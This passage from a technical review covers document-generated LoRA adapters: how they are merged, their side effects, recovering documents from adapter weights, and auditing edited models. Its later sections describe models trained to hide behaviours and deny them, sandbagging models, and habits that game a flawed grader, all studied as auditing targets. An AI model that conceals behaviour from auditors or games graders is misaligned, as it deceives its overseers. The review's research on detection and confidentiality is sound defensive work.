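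The sum of N equal-sized updates with average similarity c is √(N + N(N−1)c) times as large as one update. For five SHINE adapters this factor is about 4.8, close to the maximum of 5, while for five unrelated updates it would be 2.2. The shared part therefore becomes nearly five times as strong as the base model can handle. Dividing the sum by N returns the shared part to its normal strength but leaves each document's own part at a fifth of its original strength. Averaging the B and A matrices separately keeps the rank at 8 but creates products such as B₁A₂, which belong to neither document.

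The method that the paper proposes, also called Latent Merger, combines the documents before the generator has produced any weights. In Doc-to-LoRA it takes the vectors that enter the output heads, and in SHINE the grid of memory-token vectors. At each position it computes

z = m + g·c

where m is the mean of the documents' vectors, c is a correction from a small three-layer transformer, scaled to the size of m, and g is a learned number that starts at 0.1. The transformer has no information about the order of the documents, so the order can't affect the result. The rest of the generator, which stays frozen, then turns z into a single rank-8 adapter.

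Training uses groups of two to five SQuAD passages, with one question per passage. The model with the merged adapter learns to answer each question as it would with only the adapter for that question's passage. The table gives F1 on new SQuAD passages. With a separate adapter for each passage, Doc-to-LoRA scores 66.8 and SHINE scores 56.8.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
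|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of updates | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of updates | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| Average, reduced to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average of internal vectors | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Latent Merger was the best merging method throughout, but with ten passages it kept less than a third of the separate adapters' score with Doc-to-LoRA and just over half with SHINE. On MS MARCO, which wasn't in its training data, it beat averaging the internal vectors by 4 to 5 points with SHINE and by at most 1.5 with Doc-to-LoRA. With Doc-to-LoRA and two passages, reducing the average to rank 8 doubled the score, which is odd because the reduction only discards the average's weakest directions. The software may have applied the unreduced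 average at the wrong strength.

With 50 passages in one adapter, Doc-to-LoRA reached an F1 of 13.0, compared with 10.6 for its base model without an adapter. SHINE reached 21.5, compared with 5.0 for its base model. SHINE's advantage may come partly from the shared component, which could make the model answer in the short form that the scoring favours. Testing an adapter merged from 50 other passages would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the passages. Documents that contradict each other remain untested, and merging may make it harder to remove one of them later.

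Corrections also interfere with each other when a single adapter holds several. Cheng and colleagues combined deep conflicts in groups of three and generated one adapter from each group. The model gave the document's version for 3 of 18 facts, and for 8 of 18 with the conflict-aware boost.

### Effects on unrelated questions

Doc-to-LoRA is trained only on questions about the document, and Charakorn and colleagues tested it on unrelated ones. They generated an adapter from either the sentence "You are a useful assistant" or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens, then asked SQuAD questions that had no connection to that text. With these texts in the prompt instead, the base model scored 0.201 and 0.175, respectively. With Doc-to-LoRA's adapters it scored 0.096 and 0.126, while adapters from ordinary distillation did not lower the scores. The researchers suspect that the generator has learned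 to treat every question as being about the document, and they suggest adding unrelated questions to its training data.

Effects were smaller in other tests. Cheng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 adapters from unrelated documents, and it did about as well as before on 26 general multiple-choice questions. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 28.0%, and to 20.2% with the conflict-aware boost. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose slightly, from 65.5% to 66.7%, and to 68.0% with the boost.

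The override account may explain this, though no one has tested it. An unrelated adapter also shifts the logits a little, which can change an answer only where two candidates are close. Answers about well-known facts would then stay the same, while answers the model is unsure of, such as those to SQuAD questions without the passage, would change easily.

Boosting more layers does more damage. At a factor of 3, Gemma 2's F1 on SQuAD fell from 70.0 to 64.2 when the strongest quarter of the layers were boosted and to 47.5 when all of them were. The paper is inconsistent about doubling all layers, reporting a loss of at most about 4 points in one place and a fall from 73.0 to 21.7 in another.

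As a safeguard, Cheng and colleagues switch the adapter off unless the question and the document share a word of at least four letters. This brought TruthfulQA scores back to the base model's level. The rule misses some relevant questions, such as one about the "WHO" when the document uses "World Health Organization", but adding a list of abbreviations fixed the misses in a 20-question test. The operator has to keep at least the document's vocabulary and leave the adapter separate from the model's weights, because software can't switch off a merged adapter for a single question.

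### Stored facts that don't show up in answers

If a document says the capital of France is Lyon and the adapted model still answers "Paris", the adapter may nevertheless contain the document's claim. KID-Bench has 72 contradicted facts, each with two or three differently worded questions. With Doc-to-LoRA's normal adapters, the model gave the document's version in response to every wording for 32 facts, some wordings for 14, and none for 26. With the conflict-aware boost, the number it never gave fell to 10, so at least 16 of the 26 were already in the normal adapters.

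Related text in the prompt can also hide an injected fact, as can a question that needs a second reasoning step. Direct questions in several wordings, each in a new conversation, are more likely to reveal it. A tester who has B and A can also increase the adapter's strength, and one who has only the merged model and the original weights can do the same by scaling up the difference W′ − W. Comparing the logits with and without the adapter should show that it makes "Lyon" more likely, even when the model still answers "Paris". However, Cheng and colleagues knew which facts to ask about, while a tester without the document would first have to guess that the adapter concerns France.

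## Can the document be read back from its adapter?

A tester who could turn an adapter back into text wouldn't have to guess what the adapter was about. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of document recovery on generated adapters in *From LoRA to Language*.

Swadha and colleagues worked with *skills*, which are documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words that teach a language model a type of task, such as reviewing code. The generator comes from *LatentSkill* (2026) and has the same architecture as SHINE. For each skill, it outputs a rank-8 adapter with 21.8 million numbers for Qwen3-8B. Its training also resembles SHINE's. In the first stage, the adapted model had to reconstruct and complete about 171,000 skill documents. In the second, it had to imitate a stronger model's work on tasks. Swadha and colleagues used adapters from both stages, calling those from the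 first *document-fitted* and those from the second *task-tuned*.

### Measuring recovery

Before testing any method, Swadha and colleagues extracted a list of m key instructions from each document. A judge model then rated each instruction as fully stated, partly stated, missing or contradicted in the recovered text, which gives the score

coverage = (full + ½ · partial) / m

If a document has ten key instructions and the recovered text states four fully and two partly, coverage is 50%. Coverage ignores anything the recovered text adds, so a second measure is the share of its individual instructions that the original doesn't support.

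The *wrong-adapter control* runs each method on another skill's adapter and scores the result against the original document. A method that uses the adapter should score close to zero, while one that writes plausible generic advice scores the same with any adapter. The control doesn't catch a method that gets only the topic from the adapter and generates the rest. To test for this, a second control scores the training document that best matches the adapter as if it were the recovered text.

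### Three ways to read an adapter

The *soft-prompt writer* takes the adapter's weights as input data and never runs the base model with the adapter attached. A transformer converts all the weights into a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that take the place of word vectors at the start of a prompt. A language model then writes the document from this soft prompt and some text from the keyword method described next. Gradient descent trains the two networks together.

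The *keyword method* extracts a list of words from an adapter's weights. Adapters for different skills are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so Swadha and colleagues first subtract the average adapter, which leaves 11.6% of the original's squared norm. Two matrices per layer, 72 in total, add their output directly to the vector passed between layers. From these matrices, they find the main directions in which the adapter changes that vector, then use the base model's output layer to score words for those directions. On average, 73% of an adapter's 40 highest-scoring words occurred in its own document and 11% in the other test documents.

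Since the keywords have no order, another small network uses the weights to select the 30 best-matching lines from a bank of about 209,000 lines, all taken from training documents. A language model then writes a document from the keywords and these lines.

The *Executing Writer* runs the adapter. It attaches the adapter Δ to the base model, adds a second, rank-16 adapter φ, and prompts the combined model to write the document. Training uses 11,000 documents s with their adapters Δ(s) and minimises

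−log p( s | request ), with both Δ(s) and φ attached

Only φ changes during training. It is the same for every document, so it has to learn a general way of getting the adapted model to write out what its adapter contains. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) uses a similar extra adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed.

Swadha and colleagues trained two versions. One reads task-tuned adapters and receives only the request. The other reads document-fitted adapters and also receives the keywords and retrieved lines. The table gives results for 37 skills not used in training. Seven of them have near-copies in the training data, so one column covers only the other 30.

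| Method | Coverage | With a wrong adapter | Coverage, 30 skills | Unsupported text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training document | 26.9% | – | 15.3% | 66% |
| Keywords only | 16.1% | 3.3% | 14.6% | – |
| Keywords and retrieved lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 20.4% | 54% |
| Soft-prompt writer | 22.7% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 55% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39.9% | 39% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 37.3% | 39% |

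The soft-prompt writer scored the same with a wrong adapter, so it was not using the soft prompt and relied on the text from the keyword method. The Executing Writer relied on the adapter, and coverage for the version with text fell to 1.3% when it received the right text but the wrong adapter. On the 30 skills without near-copies, both versions recovered more than twice as much as the most similar training document contained, so they did more than recognise the topic.

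The absolute figures are less certain than the ranking. No people rated the texts, and a second judge model agreed with the first on only 272 of 485 ratings. The second model's ratings put the Executing Writer's coverage at about 60%. Swadha and colleagues examined 12 of the disagreements and found the second model too lenient in about ten. In one case it had accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as equivalent to "avoid cherry-picking".

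Even a good recovery can be wrong in the details. For a skill about a programming library, the adapter-only writer reproduced the headings and most of the code, but it wrote the function `create` as `createStore` and left out one of the functions. A similar error in a contract could change a delivery date.

The generator's first training stage taught it to produce adapters that make the base model print the document in response to a fixed instruction. Swadha and colleagues do not report what the base model prints when given that instruction with a document-fitted adapter but without φ. That comparison would show how much the writer adds.

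### Naming a document and writing it

The network that matches adapters with documents picked the right one out of 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. Each choice takes only about 7.9 bits of information (log₂ 237). Without the adapter, the writer's loss is about 2.5 bits per token, so a 1,000-token document contains about 2,500 bits that the writer can't predict.

Matching also requires a list that includes the right document, so it can confirm that an adapter belongs to a known contract but can't reveal an unknown one. A simpler check, which needs no training, scores how well an adapter's keywords fit a document. It usually distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other one. Both methods check the document as a whole, so neither is likely to detect that someone changed a single clause before generating the adapter.

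To measure how much a method learns from an adapter, Swadha and colleagues define the *adapter gap*:

gap = [ log p(s | right adapter) − log p(s | wrong adapter) ] / number of tokens in s

The gap was about 1 bit per 1,000 tokens for the soft-prompt writer, 180 for the keywords and retrieved lines, and over 5,200 for the Executing Writer. The last figure exceeds the document's 2,500 bits because a wrong adapter makes the writer predict a different document. Compared with no adapter, the right one provided about 2,000 bits. The model card for *LoRAcle*, another system that reads adapter weights, describes the same effect. Another adapter's weights raised the loss more than random numbers did.

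A coverage of 44% seems low if the adapter provides 2,000 of the 2,500 bits. The likely reason is that the 2,000-bit figure, like the Internalizer's accuracy, was measured with teacher forcing. When the writer generates text without teacher forcing, one wrong heading can lead it away from the original for the rest of the document.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the soft-prompt writer's failure, since it learned to use the adapters perfectly when trained on only eight skills. When trained on thousands, it hardly used them, even for documents in its training data. Swadha and colleagues argue that this is because an adapter affects the output only through its product with the activations, BAx, so a network given only B and A has to learn to simulate what the base model would do with them. With the Executing Writer, the base model does that computation itself.

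### Larger readers of weights

More training data might help. *LoRAcles* (2026) presents language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about it. The researchers fitted adapters to small sets of documents, then trained these models to answer questions about the documents. One example in the published training data pairs a question about what the adapted model was trained to know or do with an answer describing practical advice on managing asthma. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, about nine times as many as Swadha and colleagues used. But the answers include hallucinations and cover only the most prominent changes, and writing a short summary requires far less information than reconstructing a whole document.

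*W2T* (2026) predicts properties of an adapter from its weights, such as what it was trained for and how well it performs, and treats equivalent pairs of B and A alike. The paper recommends using these predictions to aid analysis, not as a final judgement of an adapter's safety, and warns that they could be used to profile other people's adapters on a large scale.

Reading weights works much better for tiny networks. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports up to 99% accuracy for language models that simulate small transformers from their raw weights. Even for these networks, the models use ordinary code for part of the computation, which is consistent with simulation being the difficult step.

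### Stored text and learned behaviour

The Executing Writer's results depend heavily on how the adapter was made. Swadha and colleagues used gradient descent to fit *recitation adapters*, which make the base model print a document after a trigger phrase. Both writers could read these adapters too, without any retraining. On the 37 test skills, coverage was 72 to 80% for rank-16 adapters and 92% for rank-64 adapters, compared with about 2% with a wrong adapter. On 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public benchmark, the writers recovered 90 to 93% of the instruction sentences at rank 64. Every adapter reproduced its document exactly after the trigger, so the rank-16 adapters already contained the full text, and the higher rank made it easier for the writers to read out.

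The recovered texts were also useful. Swadha and colleagues wrote 323 tasks that depend on the 41 skills. Putting the text recovered from a rank-64 adapter in the base model's prompt improved its performance 85 to 91% as much as putting the original text there.

The results were very different for *behavioural adapters*, which Swadha and colleagues made from the same 41 skills by context distillation. They used about 240 requests per skill, so the model was never trained to produce the document itself. From these adapters the writers recovered 1 to 2% of the instruction sentences, less than the 8% they scored with a wrong adapter. The adapters had clearly learned something, because attaching them gave the base model 47 to 58% of the improvement that the original skill gave, but the recovered texts gave it almost none.

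The writers had been trained only on adapters from a generator that learned to store documents, so their results on the other kind may reflect a lack of training on it. Swadha and colleagues trained another writer on 45 behavioural adapters for a smaller base model. On eight new skills, it covered 7.3% of the original, compared with 1.2% when given a wrong adapter, but the difference could be due to chance. It had also memorised its training documents. For example, for a skill about drawing architecture diagrams, it wrote about an "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation".

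They also tried exaggerating what an adapter does. At each token they computed

log p_adapter + α ( log p_adapter − log p_base )

with α = 1, and sampled the answer from the resulting distribution. These amplified answers reflected the adapter's behaviour better than the ordinary ones, but they didn't state the rules behind it.

If an instruction never influenced any of the training answers, an adapter fitted to those answers can't contain it, however good the network that generates the adapter is.

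### An agent that compares the two models

For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues also tried a method that needs no trained writer. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 5.5, runs the base model with and without the adapter, looks for situations where the adapter changes the model's behaviour, and writes a skill of up to about 800 words from what it finds.

The main test uses ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The adapter came from ordinary fine-tuning on 1,477 expert games, so there was no original document to compare with the agent's skill. To test the skill, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, played 134 new games with it in the prompt. While writing, the agent could check how often the base model chose the same action as the adapted model when given a draft, but not how many games the base model won with that draft. In a second set-up, the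 reward loop, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) revised its skill over up to five rounds and was told how many practice games each draft won.

| Base model with | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 25% |
| The adapter | 81% |
| Skill from an agent with the adapter | 58% |
| Skill from an agent with another task's adapter | 52% |
| Skill from an agent not told the task | 50% |
| Skill from an agent with ten expert games | 59% |
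| Skill from an agent with only the task description | 11% |
| Reward loop with the adapter | 65% |
| Reward loop without any adapter | 67% |

The agent's skill gave the base model 58% of the adapter's improvement, and the reward loop raised this to 71%. However, little of this seems to come from the adapter. The agent did nearly as well when given the wrong adapter, and the loop did just as well without one. A capable model can work out most of the strategy by watching the base model play. The text does have the practical advantage that it can be used with other models, while the adapter fits only its own base model. The best skill from the first set-up also raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a different model, from 5% to 55%.

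The adapter mattered when nobody could have guessed what it had learned. One older adapter converts commands for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, into configuration files that follow arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. The base model got 21% of the files exactly right with skills from this adapter, and none with skills from a wrong adapter.

In another test, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters on ALFWorld games with an unnecessary step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agents' skills stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never the wrong one. Agents that saw expert games containing the rule never found it, and neither did agents that saw only the base model. The base model rarely followed the rule after reading it in a skill, but document recovery only requires the rule to appear in the text.

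Most of a contract is just as arbitrary. Nobody could guess "40 pallets by 3 March", so if an agent found this clause, it would almost certainly have come from the adapter. But someone with an unknown contract's adapter wouldn't know what to ask, whereas the agent in ALFWorld had practice games that brought out the adapter's behaviour. The keyword method might help by naming the contract's subject, but no one has reported combining it with an agent.

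### What this implies for SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA

No one seems to have tried to recover documents from SHINE or Doc-to-LoRA adapters, so the following is inference. SHINE is closer than Doc-to-LoRA to the generator in these experiments. Anyone with the base model and an adapter from SHINE's first training stage could give the model the reconstruction command, and Liu and colleagues report low loss on reconstruction.

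The finished version of SHINE is harder to judge, because its second stage rewards only answers. The adapter-only writer still recovered 38.7% of the key instructions from task-tuned adapters, which suggests that much of the text survives such a stage. But *LatentSkill*'s second stage used only 737 examples covering eight skills. SHINE's used far more data and may have removed more of the wording. The Internalizer is trained only to reproduce documents, so its adapters are probably the easiest to read.

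Doc-to-LoRA learns only from answers, so its adapters may be as hard to read as the behavioural ones. But they could be easier to read, because its training questions are about the document's content and the answers therefore repeat many of the document's names, dates and figures, whereas answers shaped by a skill may never state the skill's rules.

The generator also reads the whole document, so its adapter might include traces of a clause that no question covered, whereas a behavioural adapter can contain only what influenced its training answers.

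Finally, a writer for Doc-to-LoRA wouldn't be limited to 45 training adapters. At 0.086 seconds each, the generator could produce 11,000 in about 16 minutes. The poor results for behavioural adapters could therefore be a misleading guide to how private a Doc-to-LoRA adapter is. Training the Executing Writer on adapters that both generators made from the same documents would test this directly.

### Auditing and confidentiality

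Any method that lets an auditor read an adapter also lets anyone else with the file read it. This matters because developers present adapters as suitable for confidential texts. Charakorn and colleagues suggest using Doc-to-LoRA for long private documents, although their reason is to save memory. *LatentSkill* presents proprietary skills as less exposed in weights than in the prompt.

The evidence for that claim is weak. *LatentSkill* tests an attacker who tries to extract the skill through prompts, and reports that the model still succeeds at 70% of ALFWorld tasks with the adapter, against 49% with the skill in the prompt. It doesn't report how much of the skill the model revealed. The test also covers only attackers who can send prompts. Swadha and colleagues used adapters from the same generator and recovered around two fifths of the key instructions, taking about two minutes per document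 once the writer was trained. They warn that releasing only the weights doesn't keep a skill private.

Keeping the generator secret may not help much, since their writers also worked on adapters that the generator hadn't produced. Merging the adapter into the base weights probably doesn't help either, because the Executing Writer only needs to run the model with φ attached, and a merged model computes the same outputs.

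At its present accuracy, document recovery is more useful to someone stealing a document than to an auditor. A competitor could benefit from two fifths of a company's instructions, but an auditor deciding whether to approve an adapter would be missing more than half of them, possibly including a harmful one. The auditor also couldn't tell which parts of the recovered text are among the 39% that the original doesn't support.

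Training generators only on answers might make the wording harder to recover, but anyone who can run the adapted model could still get answers about the contract. The owner should therefore restrict access to the adapter as strictly as access to the contract.

If the owner is willing to show the contract to an auditor in confidence, the auditor could also run the same generator on it and compare the result with the adapter in use. The two should have the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. A mismatch would show that the adapter in use wasn't made from this text alone. This check wouldn't require reading anything out of the adapter, but it seems to be untested.

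## Can an auditor tell that a model was edited and how its behaviour changed?

An auditor may only need to know that someone changed the model and which answers changed, not what the document said. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the lack of such checks is a serious safety problem, because edits take little compute and are hard to notice. After its one-off training, MEND changes ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights in under 7 seconds. MEMIT, an editing method without a trained network, takes almost 170 seconds. The edited model runs as fast as the original and usually answers unrelated questions as before. A user who spots a false answer will probably assume it is one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

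People can also download a model, change it and publish the result without anyone checking the changes. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model advertised as better at summarising news. The publisher may have improved it by fine-tuning it on news, but also separately added a few false claims. They want someone to verify that a published model results only from the training its publisher describes.

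They also answer the objection that edits can damage a model so badly that anyone would notice. Some single edits with another method, ROME, did ruin the model's output, but later versions of ROME avoided this. They add that although most people use commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change, journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer open models they can run themselves.

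Their comparison treats LoRA as a slower alternative that takes a training run and hundreds of examples. A trained generator needs neither for a new document, so their argument about time and data also applies to generated adapters. Their argument about stealth applies less well, because Doc-to-LoRA's adapters often fail to override known facts and can lower accuracy on unrelated questions.

### What the auditor has access to

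An auditor who can only send questions to the model can compare its answers with reliable sources. But the auditor can't tell from a false answer alone whether it came from the original training data or a later edit, and will find a change to one clause of a contract only by asking about that clause. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

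An auditor who has the edited weights can read the model's exact probabilities and activations, and can attach further adapters. But the auditor can't tell from the weights alone which ones were changed.

An auditor who also has the base weights can subtract them from the model's weights. Any difference shows that the model has changed. If the publisher merged a rank-8 adapter, the difference in each adapted matrix has rank at most 8, apart from rounding errors, which could hide a weak adapter. A merged Doc-to-LoRA adapter for Gemma 2 would change only the down-projections. These signs follow from how the adapters work, but no one seems to have tested them as a way to detect merged adapters.

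An auditor might even be able to identify the generator from the difference. SHINE's adapters are so similar that an auditor with a few of them could probably recognise another. *Latent Merger* found that generated adapters concentrate their effect in fewer directions than adapters fine-tuned on the same passages. This method wouldn't work for a generator whose adapters the auditor has never seen, and further fine-tuning could make the pattern harder to recognise.

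Subtracting the base weights helps less when the publisher openly fine-tuned the model. The news summariser's weights may all differ from the base weights, with the changes that encode the false claims mixed in among the legitimate ones. An auditor who finds an attached adapter knows that someone added something, but not what it does.

### Detecting edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tests whether individual edits can be detected. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and the smaller GPT-2 XL with four methods. ROME and MEMIT locate the weights that seem to store a fact and change them directly, while MEND and MALMEN use trained networks to compute the changes. For each method, they made 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, and kept those that also changed the answer to a paraphrased question.

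They then trained a simple classifier to separate edited from unedited facts, using only 63 of each. For each question, the classifier received the last layer's activations at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The table gives F1 for GPT-J, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged). For the last two columns, they trained the classifier on the other dataset and on edits to the original GPT-J, and tested it on an instruction-tuned version of the model.

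| Editing method | zsRE | CounterFact | zsRE, trained on CounterFact | CounterFact, trained on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | – | – |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 25.9 |
| No edits (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | – | – |

The classifier did worse on edits by trained networks. With GPT-2 XL, MALMEN's score in the last column was only 6.8. ROME makes the model unusually confident in the new answer, which makes the edit easier to detect. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN raises it only slightly for edited ones. More training examples didn't help with either method. Using the probabilities alone raised the score for MEND on CounterFact from 59.4 to 76.5, so the classifier is responsible for some of the weakness.

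Even with the better scores, false alarms would be a problem in an audit because most facts are unedited. If half of the test facts were edited, as in training, the precision and recall for zsRE imply about 14 false alarms per 1,000 unedited facts with ROME and about 230 with MALMEN. With MALMEN, an auditor looking for one altered fact among a thousand would have to check hundreds by hand.

The method also needs a list of facts to check and examples of edits made with the same editing method. It judges one fact at a time, and the researchers left detecting whether a model has been edited at all to later work. They excluded editing methods that store knowledge in separate modules, including LoRA, because anyone can undo such an edit by removing the module. That reasoning no longer applies once an adapter is merged into the model's weights.

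Of the methods in these tests, MALMEN is the most similar to generating adapters from documents, because a trained network computes the change, though from gradients instead of a text. Generated adapters might be even harder to detect when they contradict the base model. Cheng and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA often shifts the model towards the new answer too weakly to override the old one, so when it does override it, the margin may be small. A classifier that looks for unusual confidence would miss such a fact. Two contradictory answers with nearly equal probabilities could be a warning sign, but this is speculation.

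### Training a model to describe its own changes

A classifier needs to know which fact to check. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, wanted to ask an open question instead, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and get a true answer from the changed model itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts by fine-tuning many copies of a base model, each with a known change Δᵢ. It then trains one additional adapter D to minimise

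−log p( yᵢ | q ), with both Δᵢ and D attached

on average over all the copies, where q is the question and yᵢ the correct description of Δᵢ. Only D changes during this training. The Executing Writer in the document-recovery experiments has the same structure, except that its target is a whole document.

In the first test, each change made the model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a three-digit code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such changes as rank-1 adapters, trained D on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with D and 1.21 without it. Asking 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic averaged 1.38. The 20 questions worked about as well as D only when each began with the code, which an auditor wouldn't know.

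D also worked on higher-rank adapters, but it did less well on some models in which all the weights had changed. It could still name the topic when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, which was a new kind of trigger for D.

The other test is closer to injecting a document. A language model wrote 100 short news stories for each of 8,860 invented headlines. Each story spread the headline's content over several sentences without stating the headline itself. Goel and colleagues fitted a rank-8 adapter to each set of stories and trained a new D to give the headline. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen3-4B, again on 100 changes not used in training.

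| D trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No D attached | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each version of D was almost useless on the other task, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the narrow training data. On the news test, an auditor who knows the prompt used in training could also simply ask the adapted model for a news story and summarise it. D scored higher than this method, partly because the stories contained details missing from the headline.

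A version of D trained to name the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 right with any of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that finding the input that triggers a behaviour is harder than producing the behaviour. They compare the problem to inspecting a program that prints "yes" when given one password but stores only a scrambled form of that password. Finding the program's possible outputs is easier than finding the password.

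If the document were a contract, a description of the adapter might mention pallets and suppliers without revealing which questions now get different answers. The weights may help identify those questions, because an adapter changes a matrix's output only if the input x has a component along one of the directions to which A responds. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses this property to look for hidden content in adapters for image generators. An auditor could run thousands of questions through a language model and rank them by the size of BAx, but this would find a trigger only if some of the questions were close to it.

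### More kinds of behaviour and larger models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make DIT less narrow by using more varied training data and larger models. They call D an "introspection adapter" but don't claim that the model examines itself in any strict sense. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some mention tidal pools in any context, some add errors when asked to correct spelling, and some give correct answers to maths questions only after a password. Others combine a harmful behaviour with harmless ones meant to distract from it.

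Training uses the same loss as DIT, with a further stage to reduce invented reports. In this stage, a judge model scores reports from 1 to 10, and the adapter learns to prefer those scoring at least 7 to ones scoring at least 2 points lower. It also learns to prefer the correct description of a model to a description of an unrelated behaviour.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as promoting a country's interests. Some had learned the behaviours from invented documents, and their makers also trained the models to deny them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations when the agent could use the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internal activations. The improvement over the next-best tool is modest, and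 all of these figures are higher than they would be if the agent had made only one guess per model.

Larger models gave correct reports more often. On new models from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a base model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. For the 14-billion model, training on seven categories instead of one raised this share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and adding more categories didn't help.

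Like DIT, which never found the trigger, the introspection adapter tended to reveal effects without their causes. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with encrypted harmful requests. The adapter revealed the missing refusals in seven of them, in at least one of five attempts, but never revealed the encryption. Another model had learned 52 habits that all served to get high scores from a flawed grading system. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 found without it, but did not reveal their purpose.

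False reports are a more serious problem. When a model has none of the behaviours from training, the adapter often makes it claim one anyway, especially if the model is the unchanged base model. In a test, two models that deliberately hid their abilities reported something like this in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that weren't hiding abilities also did so in 15.8% of theirs. A single such report only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding something.

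### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour and trained it into the model. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects, for example when a customer-service model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues therefore downloaded 213 public adapters, made for many different purposes, for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

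The researchers gave each adapted model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, and a judge model scored its compliance from 1 to 5. For each category, they measured the shift by subtracting the base model's average score from the adapted model's. They then trained introspection adapters to state whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

They also changed the design. Let h₀ = W₀x be the base matrix's output and Δh the fine-tuned adapter's addition to it. An ordinary introspection adapter receives only x and adds its own output to both. The new version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), receives h₀ and Δh separately, and the layer's output becomes

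h₀ + B [ A₀ · norm(h₀) ; A_Δ · norm(Δh) ]

where norm rescales a vector, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and B, A₀ and A_Δ are learned matrices. An auditor can compute Δh only from an attached adapter or from both sets of weights, so this method needs more access than an ordinary introspection adapter.

The table gives the percentage of correct directions for adapters not used in training. A more detailed version of the test, with five possible outcomes, produced a similar pattern.

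| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Adapted model asked directly | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Classifier on activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

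DAIA does much better than asking the adapted model directly, but it beats always giving the most common answer from the training data by at most 8 points, and by about 1 point for Gemma with new categories. In the Gemma case, its F1 averaged over the three answers was also lower than the ordinary adapter's (26.3 against 36.7), which suggests that DAIA mostly chose the common answer. The test set is also small, containing about a tenth of the 213 adapters.

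For adapters that had been in the training data, the simple classifier was slightly better than DAIA on new categories, averaged over all the measures. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that classification alone doesn't show a clear practical advantage for introspection adapters. These adapters can also produce a written account. In a separate test with reports of 200 to 300 words, DAIA scored higher than the ordinary adapter in all six settings, and both scored higher than the adapted model alone. A language model wrote the reference reports, so the scores measure agreement with its summaries of the answers.

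### Would this work on generated adapters?

No published work seems to have tested edit detection, DIT or introspection adapters on the output of a document generator. The closest is *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), in which researchers attach Doc-to-LoRA adapters to the base model and ask it questions without the document in the prompt. They know which documents they put in, and their purpose is to use the generator's internal vectors to represent scientific documents.

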